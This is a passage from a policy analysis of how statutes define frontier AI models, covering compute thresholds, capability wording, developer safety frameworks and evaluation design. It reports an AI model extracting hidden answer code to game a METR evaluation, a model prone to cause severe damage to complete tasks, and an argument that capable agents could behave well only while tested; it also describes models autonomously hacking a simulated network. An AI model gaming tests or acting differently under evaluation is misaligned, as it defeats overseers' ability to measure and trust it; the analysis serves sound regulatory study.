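Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a covered model that discovers a much more efficient way to build models, which its developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold. They ask whether the successor should be covered because the idea came from a covered model. A drafter should probably answer no, since tracing the origin of every idea would be hopeless, and should rely on some other test to cover the successor.

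All these questions have workable answers, but states could choose different ones, and M-mini could then be a frontier model in one state and not in another. If a statute gives only a number, developers can choose the answers that suit them.

### How "or" widens a definition and "and" narrows it

President Biden's 2023 executive order included a general description of dangerous models, which required "at least tens of billions of parameters". For its reporting duties, the order set a temporary threshold that covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for biological data was lower because of concern that a fairly small specialised model could help someone design a pathogen.

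The version of California's SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered a model if its training met a threshold of 10^26 operations, or if it used enough computing power that the model "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version dropped the performance test and required both more than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million.

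As LawAI points out, the change made no difference at first, because a 10^26 run already cost more than $100 million. Later, the "or" in the May version would have covered efficient models that needed less computing, while the "and" in the final version would have stopped covering large models as computing became cheaper. The table applies each definition to M and three other hypothetical models, assuming the thresholds stay the same.

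| Model | 2023 order, numerical test | SB 1047, May 2024 | SB 1047, final | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, which cost over $140 million to train | Covered | Covered | Covered | Presumed systemic risk |
| A 2028 model with 5 × 10^25 operations that matches a 10^26 model from 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Presumed systemic risk |
| A later model with 2 × 10^26 operations that cost $60 million | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Presumed systemic risk |
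| A biology model with 2 × 10^23 operations | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The May version still had a gap for models like M-mini. Its performance test was based on what one could expect from the *quantity of computing* used in training. M-mini's ability comes largely from M's answers, so its developer could argue that nobody would expect much from 3.6 × 10^24 operations. A better test would be based on how the model could reasonably be expected to perform, whatever the source of its ability.

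The EU act uses compute less strictly, because crossing its threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can rebut by showing that its model's abilities do not match those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the field advances. The developer can rely on benchmark scores, or on forecasts if training has not finished. Rebuttal can exempt models that an ageing threshold still catches, but it is difficult because the developer has the burden of proof and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The developer's duties also continue while the Commission decides.

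### Adding tests of cost, revenue and spending

Legislators add money tests mainly to keep small companies out, and the choice of what to measure makes a large difference.

SB 1047 measured training cost by the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, as the developer reasonably assessed it. A company that owned its chips therefore could not count only its electricity bill. The test ignored salaries and data, and its $100 million threshold was fixed, as was the $10 million limit for fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act originally had a $100 million cost floor too, and a clause on distilled models that might have covered M-mini. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the amendments of March 2026 replaced both with California's language.

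California's $500 million revenue test classifies developers rather than models. Revenue is easy to audit and is a fairly good indicator of who can afford a compliance department, but it has little to do with how dangerous a developer's models are. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, train a model as capable as M and use it only for its own research. With no sales, it would have only the lighter duties, even though the heavier duties address internal use.

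ARI proposes a spending test instead, which would cover any developer above the compute threshold that has spent at least $100 million in the past year on training models of any kind. This test would cover a laboratory with no sales. It would also count the combined cost of several cheaper models, which SB 1047's single-model test did not do. The FRONTIER Act's "large" tier requires both revenue and spending, so it would exclude a laboratory that had not earned $50 million in three years, however much it had spent. A drafter who is worried about internal use should therefore use a spending test instead of a revenue test, or cover developers that meet either one.

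### How thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time because developers use more computing power to train them. Training compute for leading models has grown about fourfold a year, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*. At that rate, the largest training run grows tenfold about every 20 months, so the tenfold gap between the EU's threshold and California's equals less than two years of growth.

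A fixed threshold also misses more capable models over time, because developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that continued, a developer could match M with fewer than 10^26 operations after about four months, and with fewer than 10^25 after about two and a half years. The estimate covers text prediction up to 2023, so it is only a rough guide to how quickly the computing needed for a dangerous ability falls.

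The United States had a similar experience with export controls on supercomputers. In the 1990s it restricted computer exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1998 exporters had to notify the government before sending a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to any of about 50 countries, including China and Russia. Consumer products soon reached the restricted speeds, and in 1999 Apple ran an advertisement boasting that the government had classified its new desktop computer as a weapon. By 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the 1998 figure.

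Raising the limit did not stop buyers from linking many cheaper computers, each below it, and using them together. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of speed because the old formula was poorly suited to newer designs. A frontier AI law may likewise have to change what it measures as well as the threshold. But an outdated threshold that only triggers reports can do less harm than an outdated export limit, because it mostly produces unnecessary paperwork, whereas the export limit blocks sales of ordinary computers.

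### How many models are above the lines

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations by about mid-2025. It could not rule out that another 22 had also reached that level. The 33 came from only 12 companies, which supports the argument that few firms would have duties even if many models crossed the threshold.

The count is uncertain because developers disclose so little. Epoch AI rated only nine of its 33 classifications as high-precision. It estimated many of the others from benchmark scores, and when it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This uncertainty matters for models near a threshold, such as Inflection-2.5. Its developer reported using 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, below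 the EU line. But Epoch AI put the model at 10^25 because it had outperformed an earlier model that used that much compute.

The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26. The forecasts rise steeply from there:

| Threshold | Date | Forecast number of models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30, with scenarios from 10 to 80 | Epoch AI |
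| 10^26 | 2030 | Over 200, with scenarios from 61 to 528 | Epoch AI |
| 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 to 306 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives the projections for 10^26, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives those for 10^25. Both sets of projections are cumulative, so they include models that developers will have withdrawn by then. Epoch AI also counts a base model and its later versions as one, which could make its figures too low for a law that requires a report on each version.

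### Models missed and models caught needlessly

Current thresholds ignore the computing that a model uses to work on an answer, so the best evidence that they miss models comes from reasoning models. Since M-mini has 30 billion parameters and M uses 400 billion, M-mini can write about 13 times as many words of reasoning as M with the same computing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many answers. The paper gives no measurement for that ratio, but OpenAI's o3-mini showed the effect when it matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note.

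Epoch AI believes o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below 10^25 operations, based on their small size, so even the EU's lower threshold may not have covered them. If OpenAI's larger models wrote much of their training data, the Commission's counting rules could put them over the threshold, as they do with M-mini. American laws leave a wider gap in coverage, because their threshold is ten times higher and SB 53 lets no regulator designate a model below it.

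Some covered models seem to pose little catastrophic risk. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, although their compute estimates are speculative. It also includes Inflection-2, a 2023 model that was far behind the leaders by 2025. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April,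 even though tens more models were about to pass the threshold.

Maldonado calls needless coverage a "compliance tax" and sees no strong technical basis for the current thresholds. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, adds that a threshold based on a single number departs from the principle that law should be neutral between technologies. The cost of needless coverage depends on the duties it triggers, so a mistaken classification costs a small developer far more in the EU, which imposes the full systemic-risk duties, than in California, which imposes only the lighter ones.

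Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this. *Training Compute Thresholds* calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and proposes using it only as "an initial filter" for deciding which models need further scrutiny. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, but think every other measure available before release is worse. They would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. These are good reasons to use compute as a filter, but they do little to justify the present thresholds. Epoch AI counted 33 models above the EU threshold by mid-2025, and its central forecast is that more than 20 will exceed the American one by the start of 2027.

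A threshold that moved with the largest training runs would stay closer to the defenders' aim. Epoch AI's central forecast was that 11 notable models in 2030 would use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, against more than 200 in total above 10^26. Developers could not apply this rule on their own, because companies rarely disclose the size of their largest runs. A public body would have to collect the figures and announce a threshold each year. The rule would also stop covering a model once a competitor had trained another with more than ten times the compute, even if the older model could still help a novice make a biological weapon. To keep that model covered, the law would have to apply to any model that met either the compute threshold or a second test of what it could do.

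## Describing dangerous capabilities in a statute

A legal test of what a model can do must be worded so that developers can follow it and courts can apply it. Otherwise, companies have to guess what the test requires. In August 2026, ARI complained that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. A drafter can check proposed wording by asking whose performance is being compared, what tools the model has, and how likely the harm must be.

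### Capability, propensity and risk

Suppose that M has the capability to guide a biology undergraduate through growing a dangerous virus, which it could do with its filters off and its refusals trained away. In ordinary use M refuses nearly every such request, so its propensity to help is low. The developer gives the unfiltered version only to twenty laboratories it has checked, so the risk, meaning the chance of harm combined with its severity, is low too. If a thief then copies the weights, the risk becomes much higher, although M's capability and propensity stay the same. If the thief retrains M to stop refusing, that raises its propensity to help without changing its capability.

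A law that covered M only once it posed a high risk might not apply until after the theft. A law based on capability would apply throughout, even to a developer with excellent security. According to LawAI, the main advantage of a risk-based definition is that it can exclude very capable models that are demonstrably low-risk, and its main drawback is that risk is even harder to measure than capability. But nobody can usually apply a capability test until the developer has trained the model.

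A model's propensity to cause harm matters most when nobody is asking for harm. Mythos 5 was far more prone than two newer Anthropic models to cause severe damage in order to complete a task, and a law about capability alone would not account for that difference.

### "Could be easily modified to exhibit"

President Biden's 2023 executive order covered general-purpose models that performed very well, or "could be easily modified" to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health.

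The words about modification partly settle which tools and changes count. A developer could not escape the definition by training its model to refuse, because someone with the weights can often undo that training cheaply. But the order did not define "easily". Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples is easy for most engineers, but the customer's fine-tune of M would cost tens of millions of dollars, which a government could afford and a criminal gang probably could not. Ease also depends on access, because outsiders can modify a closed model only as far as its developer's fine-tuning service allows. A statute could replace "easily" with a budget, such as $100,000 of computing and a month's work by two experienced engineers, and specify whether they have the weights.

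The order's first example of a dangerous task was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This compares a non-expert who has the model with one who does not, but does not specify what other tools the second person has. Someone with a search engine and last year's chatbots faces a lower barrier than someone with only textbooks. If the second person is assumed to have older models, each new model may add only a little, and a series of models could remove the barrier without any one of them "substantially" lowering it.

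The order listed the stages of making a weapon as "design, synthesize, acquire, or use". Because of the "or", help with one stage was enough, so a model useful only for buying a toxin could have qualified. The other two examples were automated hacking of a wide range of targets and evading human control through deception. The examples followed "such as", so the list was open-ended.

High performance at a risky task was enough, even if the model was unlikely to be misused or cause harm. In practice, companies could tell whether they had to report from the order's temporary compute threshold, without relying on this wording.

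### The EU's comparison with other models

The EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares models with one another and does not mention weapons or any other danger. A model that excelled at translation but had no capability in biology could meet it. If a model could help a novice make a weapon, it might still stop meeting the definition once competitors' models became more advanced.

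The Commission can still designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, using seven criteria in Annex XIII of the act. These are the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, the results of benchmarks and other evaluations, the model's reach in the market, and its number of registered end users. The criterion on evaluations includes the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use it.

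A popular model with ordinary abilities might therefore qualify. One reason to count users, according to LawAI, is that some models may cause harm in proportion to how many people use them. But the annex assigns no weights to its criteria, so a provider cannot easily predict whether its model will qualify. Danger becomes relevant only after classification, when the provider must assess the model's systemic risks.

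### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars

American frontier laws define the harm in more detail than the capability. In the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. California's SB 53 uses the same numbers. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

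- It gives help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It acts without meaningful human oversight, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The wording around the numbers strongly affects which incidents qualify. Fifty-one serious injuries are enough, even if nobody dies. If a model helped 500 unconnected fraudsters steal $3 million each, the losses would total $1.5 billion, but no single incident would reach the threshold. The bill also excludes losses in the value of equity, so an attack that cost a listed company $200 million in repairs and $5 billion in share value would not reach the threshold either.

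For weapons, the bill compares a model's help with what anyone can find ("assistance that is not publicly available"), while SB 53 compares it with what an expert could offer ("expert-level assistance"). If M helped a student work out why a particular virus culture kept dying, its advice might be unavailable anywhere else but still below an expert's standard. Only the bill's wording would clearly cover that advice.

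The bill also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could not rely on this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. But the weapons clause has no such limit, and the developer could argue that a free open-weight model had made the assistance "publicly available". Adding the same limit to the weapons clause would rule out that argument.

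SB 53's weapons clause does not mention cyber weapons, so it would not cover a model that helped a human hacker black out a city. The clause on cyberattacks would not cover this either, because it requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight. The bill fixes this by adding "cyber".

Neither text gives the probability at which a risk becomes "material". Suppose one model carries a 1 per cent chance of an incident that kills 100 people, and another carries a 0.01 per cent chance of one that kills a million. The expected number of deaths is 1 for the first model and 100 for the second. If "material" refers only to probability, a court might apply the definition to the first model but not the second. The FRONTIER Act elsewhere directs verifiers to consider probability and magnitude together, and its definition of catastrophic risk could also combine the two.

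The bill's emergency power applies only when a catastrophic risk is "imminent", which the bill defines as "present or impending". Read literally, this covers any catastrophic risk that exists today, even if the harm is years away. A court would probably hesitate to read "imminent" so broadly, but the drafters could avoid the dispute by referring to imminent harm instead.

| Wording | Who or what the law compares | Tools and modifications | How likely the harm must be |
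|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | A non-expert with the model and one without it | Any easy modification | No minimum |
| EU high-impact capabilities | The model and the most advanced models | Tools are one factor under Annex XIII | No minimum |
| SB 53, on weapons | The model's help and an expert's | Not specified | Foreseeable and material |
| FRONTIER Act, on weapons | The model's help and public sources | Not specified | Foreseeable and material |

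### Developers' own thresholds

The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to explain how they identify thresholds for deciding whether a model has a capability that "could pose a catastrophic risk", but it does not define a dangerous capability itself. The companies' own wording therefore matters. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that their safety frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

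The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat |
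| Novel weapons | Replaces scarce world-leading expertise for a well-resourced team | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Cyber attack | No separate threshold in the policy | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. At a higher level, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace | Works like a skilled mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. At a higher level, delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time |
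| Loss of control | Plausibly able to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Related abilities listed for research, without a threshold |

OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, small increases in capability from one model to the next add up in the comparison. Anthropic similarly uses a fixed baseline for novel weapons, which is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

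The threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to word. In February 2026 Anthropic set it at the point where a model could compress two years of past AI progress into one. That could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the researchers' productivity, so in April the company specified progress, according to its log of changes. The difference is large because AI progress compounds. In the policy's example, models normally improve ninefold in a year through more computing and better algorithms. Doubling the rate of progress would make that 81-fold (9 × 9), which doubling the number of researchers would not necessarily achieve.

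In July the company revised the threshold again. It had decided that AI greatly speeding up research would not meet the threshold if other factors slowed research enough to keep the overall pace the same. This is a reasonable way to look for runaway growth, but it makes the threshold depend on the pace of the whole field. An inspector who tested one model could not determine whether the threshold had been met.

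Anthropic's loss-of-control threshold also depends on more than the model. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A developer could therefore bring a model below the threshold by restricting that access, without changing the model's weights. The access condition suits a legal duty quite well because the developer controls the access and can record it.

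### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic's September 2026 system card, a report published with Mythos 5.1, applies both biology thresholds to the model. Anthropic treated it as able to help with non-novel weapons but judged that it did not cross the threshold for novel ones. Whether a weapon is novel affects which attackers the safeguards have to stop and how much help those attackers need. For known weapons, the concern is an individual or small group with something like an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, it is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and the model would have to replace one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world.

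The word "novel" needs a definition. A doctor might consider a virus novel if one altered gene lets it defeat existing vaccines, while a virologist might consider it routine. In the February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, "novel" appeared in the name of the threshold but not in its description, which covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May the company changed the description to require only harm comparable to COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but also to require that the model "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, which makes it harder to reach.

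That change could determine whether a model such as Mythos 5 crosses the threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but called the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is close to the February wording on help, but significant help is not enough under the May wording. The February threshold also required greater harm, however.

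"Functionally substitute" is also difficult to apply. In one exercise with Mythos 5.1, teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Some teams had specialists in plant disease and others had general microbiologists, and all worked with experts in using AI. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart. This looks like substitution, but none of the experts who tested the model on weapons rated its help as equal to a world-leading expert's, and Anthropic pointed to the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that took expertise to catch. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that most of the determination depended on such failures in tests run by people. If the threshold were written into law, a judge could hear credible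 experts on both sides.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the extra restrictions on biology research it had chosen for Mythos 5, even though it had decided that neither model crossed the threshold.

### When a company's threshold becomes law

A company that writes its own threshold can act cautiously when in doubt and rewrite the threshold if it works badly. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company applied the safeguards despite this uncertainty.

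Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 passes the threshold for known weapons. A regulator with the same evidence might be unable to prove that a model had crossed a statutory threshold, so the drafter has to decide who bears the burden of proof. A law could apply to a model that "has" a capability, which the state would have to prove, or to any model unless its developer shows that it lacks the capability. If the capability concerned known weapons, the second version would probably cover Mythos 5.1.

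Copying a company's threshold into a statute can also change the level of harm the statute covers. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for threats such as human extinction or the destabilisation of global systems, and expressly declines to adopt any statutory definition. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document. A chemical attack that killed 500 people would far exceed SB 53's limit of 50 but fall far short of the scale of COVID-19. A statute that borrowed the novel-weapons threshold could therefore leave out many events that its own definition of catastrophe was meant to cover.

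ARI would have the statute specify only the subjects that every framework must address: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, offensive cyber capability, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, including loss of control. A regulator could add subjects but not remove these. Developers would express their thresholds "in terms of model behavior or evaluation results", and the regulator would set minimum standards. This wording would be easier to update than a definition in the statute, and Congress would still decide which dangers every framework must cover.

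### Models that nobody yet understands

A law could instead cover models because their abilities are unknown. LawAI calls this an epistemic element and finds a precedent in the Toxic Substances Control Act. Under that act, a company needs clearance from the Environmental Protection Agency before it manufactures a "new chemical substance". A substance is new if it is not on the agency's list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States.

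An AI version might cover every general-purpose model until a public body published a finding that it understood the model's main capabilities and risks. M would be covered when it was new and drop out later, and nobody would have to predict in 2026 which abilities will be dangerous in 2030. Toner and Fist favour a definition of this general kind. They distinguish a "thin" frontier of models with unprecedented abilities or scale from a "thicker" one that also includes models slightly behind.

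The main difficulty is deciding when a model is familiar enough. LawAI expects a law would need either a proxy for unknown capabilities or an official process for classifying models. The 10^26 compute threshold was partly such a proxy. When lawmakers chose it, the most capable models had used at most about 5 × 10^25 operations, so the capabilities of a model above the threshold would be unknown.

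Chemicals are easier to list than AI models because a substance has a fixed composition, whereas a developer can retrain a listed model or connect it to new tools. An epistemic test, which covers a model because its capabilities are unknown, would on its own stop covering a model once everyone knew it could help a novice make a weapon. The test therefore works best as a reason to investigate and report, alongside a separate rule for known dangers.

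### Bans on dangerous properties

A legislature could also prohibit a kind of AI outright. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in Science in 2024, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed that governments ban the development of sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and control the resources needed to build them. These agents are designed to prefer plans that better serve a goal over a long period. They argued that testing could not make such an agent safe, because a capable agent might recognise the test and behave well during it, and a test realistic enough to fool the agent might itself be dangerous.

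An advantage of the proposed ban on sufficiently capable long-term planning agents is that a developer knows what it trained a system to pursue, even if it cannot predict what the system will do. But the statute would have to set limits for "long-term" and "sufficiently capable". A limit of a few days could cover an agent that spends a week improving a company's software, and such work is a large part of what customers now pay for. If the limit were a year, a developer might train an agent on month-long tasks and find that it could plan for longer. The ban also has to take effect before the agent exists, so the statute would again have to use computing power and other resources as a proxy for capability.

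Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, which would set up federal testing, defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that works autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, matches or exceeds human performance in most areas, and may be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control. Much like the 2023 order, the definition also covers AI that someone could easily modify to have these characteristics. The bill asks the Department of Energy to develop options for preventing or managing such systems, but does not ban them.

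This definition would be a weak basis for a ban. It does not specify whether the human is an average person or the best expert in each field, and a system that only matches an average person would not normally be called superintelligent. The words "potentially" and "could" also make it easy to allege that a system meets the part about self-modification, and hard to disprove it. Vague wording matters little in a request for policy options, but a company facing a ban needs to know what it may build.

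### The incentive not to look

If duties begin when a developer discovers a dangerous capability, the easiest way to avoid them is not to test for one. Suppose a rival's model, N, has the same abilities as M. M's developer tests whether M can help with weapons, finds that it can, and has to restrict access. N's developer never runs the test, so it can sell N to everyone.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think this incentive would be especially harmful because the public relies on large developers for much of what it knows about the risks of advanced AI. They expect this reliance to continue even if independent testing expands greatly. They also object that regulation is supposed to help people find out which properties are dangerous and how to recognise them, so it makes little sense for its coverage to depend on people already knowing this.

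The most direct remedy is a duty to test that the developer cannot avoid by staying ignorant of what its model can do. The FRONTIER Act does this by tying its framework duty to compute, revenue and spending, so N's developer, if large enough, would have to test N. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would have the same effect without counting compute.

A statute can also hold developers responsible for what they should have known, as the word "foreseeable" in the American definitions suggests. If one model's abilities were public knowledge, the developer of another could hardly call similar abilities in its own model unforeseeable. But this standard helps mainly after something has gone wrong, and it is weakest for a model that is more capable than all the others.

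The law could go further and presume that every model above a compute threshold has a listed capability until its developer shows otherwise. Anthropic's 2024 policy similarly required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each capability threshold. The presumption would give N's developer a reason to test, because good evidence could release it from some of its duties.

The legal consequences of finding a dangerous capability also affect how willing developers are to test for it. They would have less to fear from testing if a worrying result led first to a confidential report and further tests, and if the heaviest penalties were for hiding results. An automatic ban on release would discourage testing, but it might still be justified for models whose weights would be published, because published weights can't be recalled.

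None of these remedies gives a developer an incentive to find dangerous capabilities. Under a presumption in particular, N's developer would benefit from a low score and could get one by testing N with too little time, poor tools or badly written instructions.

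## Giving evaluation results legal effect

A low score is easy to get because an evaluation result depends on the test as well as the model. The result shows what one version of a model did on a particular set of tasks, with particular tools, a time limit and a scoring rule. If a statute attaches consequences to the result but doesn't specify those conditions, the developer can choose the ones that suit it.

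### Conditions the law has to fix

The report on OpenAI's o1 model by US AISI (2024), the federal testing centre since renamed CAISI, has separate headings for the design of the agent, the number and cost of attempts, the treatment of uncertainty, the model's settings and the review of transcripts. A legal rule needs at least as much detail. For M, it might look like this:

| Condition | A possible rule for M |
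|---|---|
| Version | The weights that the developer will release, with a new test if it trains them further |
| Safeguards | Filters off for a test of capability, and a separate test of the finished product with everything on |
| Tools | The software and internet access that a skilled attacker would have |
| Time and budget | At least 50 million tokens per attempt, and more if the score is still rising |
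| Elicitation | Two weeks of work on prompts and tools by experienced testers, including some further training of M |
| Scoring | A definition of success, a number of attempts and a rule on cheating, all written down before the test |
| Tester | Someone whose income does not depend on the result |

The version tested matters because developers keep training their models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it three times in ten tries. A newer checkpoint of the same model managed six in ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Luck could easily produce that gap in so few attempts, but the newer checkpoint also solved a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten. A certificate for the first checkpoint would therefore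 have been a poor guide to what the second could do.

Scoring rules can matter even more. METR (2026) estimated the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would take. The model often broke the rules, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted such attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. R&D World reports that excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and that METR considered none of the three figures robust.

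If a statute set its threshold at 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it under the first scoring rule and above it under the other two. The statute therefore has to specify the scoring rule. It also has to cover tests that produce no usable answer, preferably by treating the model as untested so that the duty to test remains.

### From publication to prohibition

The same evaluation result can have mild or severe legal effects. The table lists these effects in order of severity, along with the downside of acting on a score that is wrongly high.

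| Legal effect | Example | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer publishes M's score and the test conditions | A misleading figure that the developer can correct |
| Notice to government | The developer informs the regulator within days of a high score | Some wasted official time |
| Presumption | The law treats M as dangerous unless its developer shows otherwise | More tests |
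| Added safeguards | Only customers whom the developer has checked can use M for biology | Legitimate users wait or lose access |
| Bar on use | Nobody may use M until a later test clears it | Months of lost work for the developer and its customers |

ARI's proposal would have developers publish evaluation results when they release a model and state in their safety frameworks at what point they will notify federal authorities.

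The law could presume from a high score that M has a listed capability, or from a low score that its developer took reasonable care. The second presumption would help the developer in court after an accident. ARI rejects it and would not let any examination result give a developer immunity or a safe harbour. That seems right while low scores are so easy to produce, although it removes one reward for testing well.

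A law can also require safeguards before the evidence is conclusive. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" level for hacking ability. After preliminary tests of a forthcoming model, Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that level and had scaled up testing of its safeguards and security. A statute could use the same trigger and require added safeguards whenever a developer could not rule out a listed capability. Developers would then gain nothing from poor testing. But many harmless models would need the safeguards too, because ruling out a capability takes a lot of evidence.

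### What a run of failures proves

Suppose M tries to break into a test network 30 times and fails every time. Its true success rate, meaning the share of attempts that would succeed in the long run, may still be above zero. If that rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. The highest rate that the result leaves open, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

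(1 − p)^30 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

M could therefore still succeed in up to about 9.5 per cent of attempts. To bring the limit down to 1 per cent, the tester needs 299 attempts without a success, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is no more than 0.05.

The calculation also applies to an attacker. Someone with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts. Whether 1 per cent is an acceptable limit thus depends on how easily the attacker can try again. A hacking agent can repeat an attack hundreds of times, while a person trying to grow a virus may need weeks for each attempt.

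Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. If a broken tool made M fail, it probably made M fail all 30 times, so the tester learned little more than one attempt would have shown. Thirty attempts at one task are also weak evidence of how M would do at another.

### Where to put the pass mark

A pass mark is the highest number of successes a model can have and still pass. The table shows the chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model that succeeds in 30 per cent of attempts, and of wrongly failing a weaker one that succeeds in 5 per cent.

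| Attempts | Pass mark | Chance that the dangerous model passes | Chance that the weaker model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 successes | 3% | 40% |
| 10 | 1 success | 15% | 9% |
| 10 | 2 successes | 38% | 1% |
| 30 | 4 successes | 3% | 2% |

With ten attempts, a stricter pass mark lets fewer dangerous models through but stops more weak ones. Increasing the attempts to 30 reduces both errors, so a statute that sets a pass mark also has to set the number of attempts.

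False alarms also matter more when dangerous models are rare. If 5 models in 100 were dangerous and the other 95 were like the weaker one, a ten-attempt test with a pass mark of one would fail about four of the dangerous models and eight of the others, so two thirds of the models that failed would be harmless. That would be acceptable if failing led to a second test, but much less so if it led to a ban.

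### A simulated company network

In November 2026 AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulation of a fictional research company's computer network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, unlike The Last Ones, had no planted way in. AISI spent five months building and securing the simulation with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

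In the task Zorz (2026) describes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, each model started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials for the company's systems. It had to obtain the password data that would give it control of the research department's Windows computers. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this objective.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

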